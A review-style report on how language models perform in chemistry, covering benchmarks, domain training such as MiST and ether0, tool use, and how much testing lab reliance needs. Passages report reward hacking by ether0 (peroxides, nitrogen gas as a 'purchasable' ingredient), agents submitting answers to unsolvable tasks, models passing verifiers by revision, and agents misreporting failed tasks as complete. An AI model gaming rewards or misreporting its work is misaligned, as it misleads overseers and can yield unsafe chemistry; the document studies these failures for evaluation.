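If expensive experiments cause the lag, other experimental sciences should show it too. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares three subjects directly, using 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models tested, which had no web access, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

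Chemistry was the hardest subject for the experts and, on average, for the models. The experts answered 8.8% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. People don't read molecules as tokens or learn by reinforcement learning on proofs, so their low score suggests that the chemistry questions were harder to answer without doing the experiment. But the experts' chemistry score is based on only about nine correct answers out of 100, and different experts answered the questions in each subject.

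The experts had one clear advantage, which was that they could better judge which questions they would get right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they rated a question. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about a year old by December 2026.

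FrontierScience, a test that requires no new experiments, gives the opposite ranking. Wang and colleagues found that models did best in chemistry, on both its olympiad problems and its research questions. Models therefore do worse in chemistry when they have to predict a measurement, but not in general.

In materials science, the same gap appears within a single model. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 330 multiple-choice problems about the results of real materials studies. Qwen3.5-35B scored 36.7% on these problems, compared with 94.8% on MaScQA, a set of entrance-exam questions. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7% on *FrontierMat*. On problems with several correct options, 83% of the general-purpose models' wrong answers included a plausible-sounding outcome that the study did not support.

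Linking scales also made problems harder. To predict the strength of a woven composite, for instance, a model has to work out from the arrangement of the yarn how the fibres share a load, and from that how strong the whole part is. Models scored 8.7 points lower on such problems than on comparable ones at a single scale.

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-35B further, mostly on materials papers, and its score rose to 55.4% without any new experiments. This supports the data explanation, because the model had evidently not yet learned everything useful in the published literature. However, some of the gain may come from more cautious answering. The test gives half marks for an incomplete answer and none for an answer with a wrong option, and the trained model rarely added wrong options to a complete answer.

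*Computational data as the fuel for AI in chemistry* credits the success of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to more than 200,000 experimental entries in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold is not a language model, but it could learn from slow, expensive experiments because biologists had shared their results in one public collection. Reaction chemists also have large collections, but these contain few failed reactions and often omit the reaction conditions.

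In physics, faulty test questions had hidden much of the progress. Ansari and colleagues had physicists check six benchmarks and correct or remove the flawed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, before the audit and 87.5% on the 54 problems that remained afterwards. Dropping questions can't explain most of the increase, because even if the model had failed all 14 problems that the physicists did not audit, leaving those out would have raised its score only to about 40%.

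The same audit raised the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%, mostly by removing questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers on the original 202 questions and 91 on the 116 that remained. Physics problems with definite answers look nearly solved. But *PRL-Bench* (2026) reports scores below 50 for the strongest models on longer research tasks in theoretical physics, which need no laboratory. Unless faulty grading lowered those scores too, expensive experiments are not the only reason models do worse on research than on exams.

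### Whether general progress will close the gap

A more optimistic view is that chemistry only lags behind mathematics and coding, and that general models will catch up as they improve, without being specially adapted to chemistry. Their fast improvement at reading chemical structures supports this view, as do experiments on reinforcement learning. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics raised a model's score on a programming test by 24 points, although the training questions contained almost no programming. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science all benefit from training in other areas.

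The second study also found that performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved little with training on other subjects, probably because these tasks are rarer in pretraining text. In chemistry, textbook explanations are common in that text, but tables of failed reactions are rare.

When Yang and colleagues trained their small model on mathematics, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 9 points, compared with 27 points when they trained it on science questions. The mathematics training raised the score from about 10% to 20%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so some of that gain may come from giving more usable answers. The science training used multiple-choice questions, so it could have taught the format as well as the subject.

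The order of training mattered too. This model scored 40.8% on GPQA when trained on mathematics and then science, slightly better than the 38.3% it scored with science alone, but only 25.4% when trained on science and then mathematics. Large commercial models train on many subjects together and may not lose ability in science in the same way.

Across 15 models, SciPredict scores correlated at about 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If that exam is taken as a rough measure of general reasoning, differences in general reasoning account for about a fifth of the variance in SciPredict scores (0.46² = 0.21). With so few models, the true share could be much higher or lower.

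Selection scores hardly rose across the models that OpenAI tested on MedChemBench, although the optimistic view is that they will rise with the next general models, even without new laboratory data. Reasoning may still improve the scores, since the experts in SciPredict could at least tell which outcomes were predictable. But those experts were wrong on about 95% of the questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment, and a model that reasons better may also need the experiment for many of those.

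## Training for chemistry and giving models chemistry software

Developers can train a general-purpose model further on chemistry or connect it to software that does part of the work exactly, though general-purpose models may also catch up in chemistry without either. Both methods usually raise accuracy on the tasks they target, but fewer studies have measured their effect on robustness.

### Three stages of training

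*Further pretraining* continues a model's original training in next-token prediction, but on chemical text. *Fine-tuning* on instructions trains it on questions paired with answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last.

Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MiST*, took two small Qwen2.5 models through all three stages. The pretraining text had about 2.9 billion tokens, mostly from research papers and web pages about chemistry. They inserted each compound's SMILES string wherever its name appeared, so that the models would learn to connect the two. Fine-tuning used more than three million examples, including translations between names and strings. *Chem-R* (2025) also began with pairs of names and strings, before any training in reasoning.

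The last stage was reinforcement learning on a single task. The table shows the accuracy of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. It answered the naming questions in the first column directly and wrote out its reasoning for the other two tasks.

| Training so far | IUPAC name to SMILES | Predicting the product | Naming the reaction type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Further pretraining | 0.2% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
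| … and fine-tuning | 65.7% | 25.2% | 30.1% |
| … and reinforcement learning on products | 65.2% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| … or on reaction types | 61.7% | 12.6% | 63.9% |

Bran and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with raising the score for naming the reaction type from 10.9% to 63.9%. The task has ten possible labels, so the untrained model was close to guessing. However, the 10.9% is the smaller model's score, and fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had produced about a third of the larger model's gain.

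Further pretraining seems to have done little by itself, but it may have prepared the model for the later stages. On ChemBench, the smaller model scored 35% at first, 41% with fine-tuning alone and 45% with both further pretraining and fine-tuning. The extra pretraining helped in most topics but not in toxicity and safety. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports a similar pattern for science in general. Models trained on science data in an extra stage before fine-tuning scored 17 to 28 points higher on the hardest GPQA questions than models fine-tuned on the same data.

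### What the base model must already know

Reinforcement learning can only reward a right answer that the model produces. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

When each answer has a 25% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct is 90%, but it falls to 0.8% when each has a 0.1% chance. At that rate, the model learns nothing from more than 99 questions in 100. When Bran and colleagues skipped the first two training stages and trained the original 7B model directly on reaction products, its accuracy stayed at zero.

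They name two conditions for success. The first is *symbolic competence*, the ability to read and write chemical notation. To measure it, they took 10,000 molecules, damaged their SMILES strings by randomly deleting grammar characters, and compared how probable the model found the two sets:

score = (mean for valid strings − mean for damaged strings) / pooled standard deviation

The 7B model scored 0.97 before fine-tuning and 1.74 after. If the values follow normal distributions of equal width, the model would prefer the valid string in about 75% of random pairs before fine-tuning and 89% after. The second condition is *latent chemical knowledge*. The team measured it in the same way, by comparing true descriptions of compounds with descriptions containing a sentence about another compound.

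Hu and colleagues' simpler questions also suggest that these two abilities are separate. Reasoning models matched a compound they recognised to its properties about 90% of the time, but they often failed to write its SMILES string.

Bran and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning works only if a model's symbolic competence score is above 1.5. Their evidence is limited to two sizes of one model family, in which the score correlated with later accuracy at about 0.6. A high score is not sufficient for good performance, since the 7B model scored 1.67 after further pretraining alone but converted only 0.2% of names correctly.

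### ether0

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. FutureHouse trained ether0 without further pretraining on chemistry. But its base model, Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters, may not have needed it. In later tests by Bran and colleagues, a Mistral model of that size scored 2.32 for symbolic competence, the highest of the larger models they tested. The much bigger Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.09.

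The training set had 640,730 problems in 375 subtasks, although the conference version of *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* gives 577,790 problems. The answer was always a molecule or a reaction. Some tasks had one right answer, such as the product of a reaction, and others had many, such as a more soluble version of a given molecule. For properties that no program predicts well, including scent and toxicity, the model chose between compounds that chemists had already measured.

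Training went through four steps:

1. The base model learned from 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which another model had shortened. The team kept wrong answers too, because the aim was to teach the form of the reasoning.
2. Seven copies of the model learned different groups of tasks by reinforcement learning.
3. A single model learned from the copies' correct answers.
4. That model went through reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

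In the final step, an answer earned 1 point if it was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. At times, up to 90% of the questions in a batch gave no training signal because their answers were all right or all wrong. The team therefore kept a store of questions that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it.

ether0 beat the general-purpose models of early 2025, and four human contractors who had only a drawing program, on every task with an open answer. On multiple choice it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. A version trained without written reasoning did worse on most tasks, though reasoning brought no clear benefit in solubility editing or in completing a SMILES string.

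In reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and stayed below 30% when Narayanan and colleagues retrained it on ether0's roughly 60,000 reactions. They conclude that reasoning models need much less data. ether0 did need fewer reaction examples, but its base model, Mistral-Small, had already learned from a huge amount of text, probably including chemistry, while the retrained Molecular Transformer was trained from scratch.

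### Exploiting the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. Suppose the task is to write a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O₂. Ethylene glycol, `OCCO`, is a sensible answer. `COOC` has the same formula and RDKit accepts it, but it is a peroxide, and peroxides can explode.

ether0 learned tricks of this kind. It inserted peroxides to use up the required oxygen atoms, and it added hydrazine groups, which contain two linked nitrogens, to make molecules more soluble. Hand-written rules, learned models and the drug-likeness score QED all failed to stop this.

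The team succeeded by comparing answers with molecules that chemists had made. They collected all the rings in those molecules, and all the fragments consisting of an atom and its surroundings up to two bonds away. The program then rejected any answer with a ring or fragment that was not in the collection. However, it also rejects good molecules that have a new kind of ring.

Even then, ether0 used nitro groups too often. They are common in chemistry but usually unwelcome in a drug, so in the last 50 training steps the team gave extra reward for correct answers without nitro groups or several other unwanted groups.

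The model found other ways to exploit the rules when planning syntheses. Andrew White, one of ether0's developers, recalled on the podcast Latent Space that it added nitrogen gas to its list of ingredients. Nitrogen satisfied the rule about purchasable materials because chemists can buy it, but it took no part in the reaction. The model also proposed trivial acid–base steps that moved a single atom. White eventually built a large catalogue of purchasable compounds to prevent these exploits.

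The final reward for synthesis accepted a route if its ingredients could be bought and the Molecular Transformer predicted the right product from them. That program was wrong on more than a third of ether0's own reaction-prediction test, so the reward probably accepted some reactions that would fail in the lab. The solubility reward also relied on a learned model rather than a measurement. Rewards like these are quick to compute but less reliable than comparing two canonical SMILES strings.

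The reward did not depend on the quality of the model's reasoning, which got worse during training and came to include typos, invented chemicals and foreign alphabets. When the team removed examples with Arabic characters before the final training stage, the model began to use Cyrillic ones. Filtering out bad reasoning raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

### Higher accuracy without robustness

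Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 for some robustness. They used randomised SMILES strings and several wordings of each task, and in the final stage Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 75% of the problems. Half of the rewrites added irrelevant details, such as a story about colleagues in a laboratory. This should make ether0 less sensitive to notation and phrasing on the tasks it learned, but the main results give only its accuracy, not how often rewording a problem changed its answer.

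Outside those tasks, ether0 lost its base model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation over several turns. This fits its trouble giving numbers and lists on MolecularIQ.

*MiST* shows how narrow training can cause this kind of damage. After fine-tuning, the 7B model predicted 13.2% of reaction products correctly when it answered directly and 25.2% when it reasoned first. Reinforcement learning on reaction types left the direct score at 13.2% but cut the score with reasoning to 12.6%, a loss of 63 correct answers on a test of 500. The model had apparently kept its knowledge of products, but reasoning no longer helped it use that knowledge. Perhaps it had learned to reason towards one of ten labels, which never requires writing a new molecule. Training on product prediction did not similarly harm the model's ability to name reactions.

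Accuracy doesn't make a model robust to a user's objections either, as tests of the Resonance models showed, and Yan and colleagues found that training for consistency isn't enough to make a model accurate. Developers who want both have to train for both, and then test the model on tasks left out of training.

### One call to RDKit

Chemistry software helps in a different way from training, because the model no longer has to do every step itself. For example, if a user asks how many rings there are in `C1CCC(N2CCCC2)CC1`, the software can count them.

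1. The model recognises that this is a counting problem and chooses a tool that counts rings.
2. It writes a command with the tool's name and the SMILES string, then stops.
3. The program that runs the model passes the string to RDKit, which builds the molecular graph. With 11 atoms and 12 bonds, it has 12 − 11 + 1 = 2 rings.
4. The program adds the number 2 to the conversation, and the model uses it in its answer.

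RDKit gives the same ring count for a randomised SMILES string or a Kekulé form, so this kind of tool improves robustness as well as accuracy. But the model still has to copy the string correctly. If it changes both 2s to 1s, the ring digits pair up wrongly and RDKit receives a different molecule. The ring count is still 2, so the user has no warning that a later question about ring sizes will get a wrong answer.

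Two systems from 2023 made this approach well known in chemistry. *ChemCrow* (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, from literature search to a robotic synthesis platform, and examined 14 uses. Coscientist, by Boiko and colleagues, combined several language models that could search the web, read documents and run code. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), Coscientist's experiments included a synthesis of ibuprofen and the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Both systems were demonstrated on only a handful of tasks, so the results could not show how often tools help.

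### Where tools helped and where they hurt

Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *ChemToolAgent*. Their system gives a model 29 tools. The model writes a thought about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. The table compares two models from 2024 with and without this system.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
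|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predicting side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Predicting the product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Retrosynthesis | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| School and college questions (MMLU) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate questions (GPQA) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

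Scores on the first four tasks improved, most of them by a large amount, while the exam scores mostly fell. Both models lost points on both MMLU and GPQA, but the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the samples are small (70 questions for MMLU, 93 for GPQA, and 50 for each of the first four tasks).

Yu and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors with a chemist's help. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the errors came from the tools. Many of the tools are neural networks that predict a product or a property, and the language model repeated their mistakes. The two models' nearly identical scores fit this explanation. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of the errors were in reasoning, usually a small mistake partway through a sound approach. The team suggests that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question, and that a tool's output may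 conflict with what the model learned in training.

Giving models retrieved documents has similarly mixed effects. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five relevant passages with each of 1,932 questions. Scores rose by an average of 17.4% from a low starting point, or about five percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 42.0% to 50.7% and o1 from 50.0% to 58.1%, but neither improved on the MMLU questions, and the chemistry model ChemLLM scored lower with the passages.

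The biggest gains were on open questions about molecules and reactions. With GPT-3.5, retrieving from patents alone raised the score on these questions from 29% to about 56%, more than retrieving from all the collections together, while textbooks hardly changed it. The patents may well contain the same reactions as the questions, or very similar ones. If so, retrieval would work well for known chemistry but much less well for unpublished reactions.

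### New ways to fail

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) explains why chemistry software is hard for general-purpose models to use. Many tools look alike but rest on different assumptions, tools accept only strictly formatted input, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. The table lists the main failures. The first, second and fourth examples are invented, and the others come from Liu and colleagues' tests of research agents in *Crucible*.

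| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Using a program that estimates solubility when a measured value is available |
| Malformed input | Sending a trade name to a tool that accepts only SMILES |
| Unsuitable settings | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning chose a poor description of an ion's electrons, and all six calculations finished but gave an energy barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol |
| Misread output | Taking a logarithm of solubility for grams per litre |
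| Correct result ignored | A tool reported that a structure had the wrong formula, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked it first |
| Unsupported result | DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeded its computing budget, estimated the missing energy and submitted twice the right value |

When input is malformed, the model may get an error message. The other failures are harder to notice because the software runs normally and returns a plausible number. They also accumulate over a long task, and GLM-5.3 averaged 14 calls per task in *Crucible*.

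Training can improve how well models use tools. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter agent trained to call chemistry tools averaged 91.8% on six kinds of task. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also had tools, and chose the right tool more often, especially on complex tasks. The larger models had not been trained to use this set of tools, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of practice with the tools than about knowledge of chemistry.

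### With and without tools in 2026

Liu and colleagues ran all 14 of their models, which have open weights, on the same research tasks with and without the tools. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.129 | 0.404 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.194 | 0.389 |
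| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 |

With tools, every model roughly doubled its score or did better. Tools also widened the differences between models, which suggests that skill in using software explains part of the ranking. Some of the gain was inevitable, because the optimisation tasks give no credit for reaction conditions that an agent hasn't tested, and a model without tools can't test any. The comparison also leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might gain less if they can already do more without tools.

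These studies suggest that exact software can remove most failures in counting atoms and rings, calculating molecular weights and checking whether two strings describe the same molecule. It can also remove many failures in converting names, though ChemToolAgent still got 30% of them wrong. The answers to all these tasks follow from the molecular graph or a database entry, and the strongest models of late 2026 need the least help with them.

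Software helps much less when a model must weigh conflicting evidence. In one *Crucible* task, GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% for a reaction whose measured yield was 0.5%. Its reasoning included the possibility that an additive might disable the palladium catalyst, but rejected this as "speculative". For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions by the 14 models came within ten percentage points of the measured yield.

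Seven of the design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. The agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met. When they worked out structures from spectra, their most common error was finding the right formula but the wrong arrangement of atoms. A program can confirm a formula, but choosing between arrangements requires weighing several signals.

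Tools also leave the choice of experiment to the model. In the optimisation tasks, an agent picks reaction conditions, receives the yield that chemists had measured for them, and picks again until its budget runs out. If y is the best yield it finds, its score is

(y − r) / (m − r)

where m is the highest yield available and r is the best yield that the same number of random choices would find on average. A negative result counts as 0.

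Ling-3.0-Flash, which came twelfth overall, did best, but it scored only 0.464, less than half of the possible improvement over random choice. GLM-5.3, which came first overall, scored only 0.333. The tasks with Suzuki couplings help explain the difference. In these tasks, an agent had to choose a ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium catalyst and changes how it behaves. Triphenylphosphine, an old and simple ligand, gave the highest average yield in most of them. The three best models overall started with the more elaborate ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, although the tool would have given them its exact yield.

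## What has to be shown before a model is relied on

How reliable a model has to be depends on how people use its answers and on what could stop a mistake before it does harm. GLM-5.3 predicted a high yield for a reaction that barely worked, but this did no harm because it was only a test. The same mistake would waste an afternoon if a chemist tried the reaction once, and far more if an automated laboratory used up a rare starting material on it.

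### Three uses of one model

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes rating the risk of using a model by combining two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be.

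The draft gives two invented examples. In one, a model's output alone determines which volunteers in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks photographs of vials for the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium.

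The same reasoning applies to a model that suggests papers to read, proposes a compound for a chemist to review, or sets the conditions for a reaction that runs overnight with nobody present. Let C be the loss from an error that nobody catches, q the share of errors that someone or something catches in time, and L the average loss per answer that the laboratory will accept. The highest acceptable error rate is then

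e = L / ((1 − q) × C)

Here it is for some invented figures.

| Use | C | q | L | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting reading | $10 | 0% | $1 | 10% |
| Proposing a compound for review | $2,000 | 50% | $200 | 20% |
| Setting conditions, nobody present | $100,000 | 0% | $10 | 0.01% |
| The same, with an automatic safety cut-off | $100,000 | 99% | $10 | 1% |

Proposing compounds tolerates the most errors because chemists expect most new compounds to disappoint, and one success makes up for many failures. Running a reaction unattended requires an error rate 1,000 times lower than suggesting reading does. A cut-off that stops 99% of dangerous runs makes the acceptable error rate a hundred times higher, but the laboratory then has to show that the cut-off works. Dollars are a crude measure of an injury, so a real laboratory might set L much lower for the last two rows.

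A requirement that the model be reliable can be tested only if it includes a number. For the overnight reaction, the requirement might be that the model proposes unsafe conditions less than 0.01% of the time on reactions from this laboratory's own work, written in any notation the staff use.

### Confidence and abstention

A model with too high an error rate may still be usable if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. To test its calibration, testers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*:

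ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The table shows an invented model that predicted whether 200 reactions would work. The last two columns show what happens if it answers only at that level of confidence or above and otherwise abstains, which is called *selective answering*.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when it answers |
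|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 40% | 85% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 70% | 81% |
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 100% | 73% |

The gaps are 10, 5 and 5 points, which gives an ECE of 7 points. Abstaining when confidence is below 95% cuts the error rate from 27% to 15% but leaves 60% of the questions unanswered.

Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only if

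p > k / (k + 1)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9, the confidence threshold for using an answer is 90%. The answers that the model in the table gives with 95% confidence would pass, but only 85% of them are right, so they score −0.5 on average. A threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so testers should choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another.

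Low calibration error isn't enough either. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 73% would have an ECE of zero here, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

The chemistry results of 2025 and 2026 are discouraging. In ChemBench, stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for most of the models asked to give it. In SciPredict, the models were no more accurate on the questions they rated predictable, so restricting them to those questions would have reduced the number of answers without improving accuracy. Human experts were more accurate on the questions they rated predictable, so the same restriction could have helped them. The agents in *Crucible* rarely abstained, even on design tasks with no solution. None of these studies tested the newest closed models of late 2026, which may do better.

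Agreement among repeated answers can also serve as a measure of confidence, though not for a model that gives every compound the same label.

### Reliability over repeats

Small error rates compound over repeated runs, as they do over the steps of a procedure. A model that succeeds on 99% of runs has about a 37% chance of succeeding on 100 independent runs in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of 100 successes in a row, it has to succeed on 99.95% of runs. An automated laboratory that runs ten reactions a day does 3,650 a year, and with a 99.9% success rate per run it has about a 3% chance of a year without a failure.

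A model's failures are often not independent, and their pattern affects how reliable the model is in use. Suppose one model always fails on one reaction in a hundred and never on the rest, while another fails at random 1% of the time. Each has about a 37% chance of completing 100 different reactions without a failure. If the laboratory instead repeats a single reaction 100 times, the first model has a 99% chance of succeeding every time, while the second still has only a 37% chance. A laboratory with a fixed set of reactions can find the first model's failures in advance and exclude those reactions.

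A single score does not show how consistently a model answers the same question correctly. In five runs of ChemIQ, o3-mini answered 71% of the questions correctly at least once and 33% correctly every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap on easy questions. Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. For the main score, a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly over repeated attempts.

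The best of 18 models scored 92.4%. Rojas (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly but averaged 85.8% on the main score. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each right 97% of the time, are all right 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models in a chart. All 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families when they didn't have to succeed every time, but the least consistent scored 18.6%.

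GPT-6.2 Astra missed 7.6% of families under a strict rule, so Rojas's suggestion that it gets one easy question in thirteen wrong doesn't follow. The exam needs no specialist knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about chemistry. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is the exam's most relevant result for a laboratory, because a model that watches a reaction through a camera would depend on reading images correctly.

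### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model sets the conditions for n independent test reactions and makes no unsafe choice. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any error rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small e,

e ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, known as the *rule of three*. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

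| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Thirty good reading lists are enough to support the first use. The overnight reaction needs 30,000 clean trials without a cut-off, but only 300 with one. An expert or a program can often judge whether the proposed conditions are safe, so testers don't have to run every trial in a flask. But someone still has to collect thousands of suitable reactions and decide what counts as safe for each.

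Chemistry benchmarks are much smaller than this. A model could solve all 99 problems in MedChemBench and still have an error rate of 3%, or handle all 404 scenarios in LabSafety Bench correctly and still fail in 0.7% of cases.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten wordings of one question tell testers less than ten different questions, because a model that gets one wording right will probably get the others right too. If each question has m versions, and the results within a question have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth only about

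n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten versions each of 300 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 545, and a clean record rules out error rates above 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

A laboratory has to start counting trials again with each new version of the model, because the old trials tested a different system. Companies update commercial models every few months, so a laboratory that needs 30,000 trials has to keep using a fixed version or find a cheap way to repeat them.

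### Benchmark questions and real use

The rule of three assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the ones the model will face in use. Benchmark questions almost never are, because benchmark developers choose them to separate one model from another. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it when chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests (University of Sydney, 2026). Kelly and colleagues similarly kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is therefore probably lower than its score on ordinary easy questions would be.

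The selection of benchmark problems can also make a model look better than it will be in use. Published problems come from projects that worked well enough to publish, and research laboratories do a lot of unusual chemistry. Suppose a model is right on 99% of routine reactions and 80% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with nine routine reactions for every unusual one, it scores about 97%. In a laboratory where half the reactions are unusual, it is right 89.5% of the time.

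Real requests are also messier than exam questions. ShellBench, an agent benchmark that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released in November 2026, is designed to reproduce this. Its 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses, follow patterns in more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents, and the files include outdated records and some planted malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 62.5%, and that 15.7% of attempts across all models failed at least one safety check. These are office tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to chemistry, but the same method can be used to test models there.

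A laboratory can also test the model on its own reactions before relying on it. For a few months, the model proposes conditions for every reaction, the chemists ignore the proposals and work as usual, and someone later compares the proposals with what the chemists did. This tests the model on the laboratory's real records, including odd abbreviations and half-finished notes. The sample will probably be too small to rule out rare accidents, and the comparison can't show what would have happened under conditions that the chemists didn't try.

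### Layers of checking

Few laboratories can run 30,000 trials, so most have to catch errors after the model makes them. They can use four kinds of check, each of which misses some errors.

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A product with a five-bonded carbon, or a temperature above a fixed limit | A possible molecule that the reaction doesn't make |
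| Second method, such as a specialised reaction model | A product that only the language model would predict | A mistake that both learned from the same patents |
| Expert | A solvent that could react violently with the oxidant | A small loss of potency, or a fault on page 40 of a long plan |
| Small-scale experiment | A reaction that gives no product | Overheating that begins only in a larger flask |

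The last example follows from geometry. A 10-litre flask has 1,000 times the volume of a 10-millilitre flask of the same shape, but only 100 times the surface area. Each millilitre of mixture then has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stayed cool in the small flask may boil over in the large one.

The expert's example is the DMSO that chemists removed from the plan in the OpenAI and Molecule.one project. An atom-counting program would not have flagged it.

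If check i catches a share qᵢ of the errors that reach it, the share of answers that are still wrong after all the checks is

e × (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)

If 10% of answers are initially wrong and four successive checks catch 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the errors that reach them, 0.12% of the answers remain wrong. That figure assumes that the later checks work as well on errors the earlier ones missed as on any others. If a fifth of the initial errors are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least 2% of the answers stay wrong, about 17 times as many. Adding a fifth check of a different kind would then help more than improving the existing four.

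A verifier also becomes weaker when the model can revise its answer until it passes, as the *MolLean* experiments on retrosynthesis showed. The safest arrangement includes at least one check that the model has neither seen nor trained against.

The model's own report can't serve as one of the checks, because agents often report completing tasks they failed. A language model also can't be the only check for hazards while the best models in LabSafety Bench miss three in ten.

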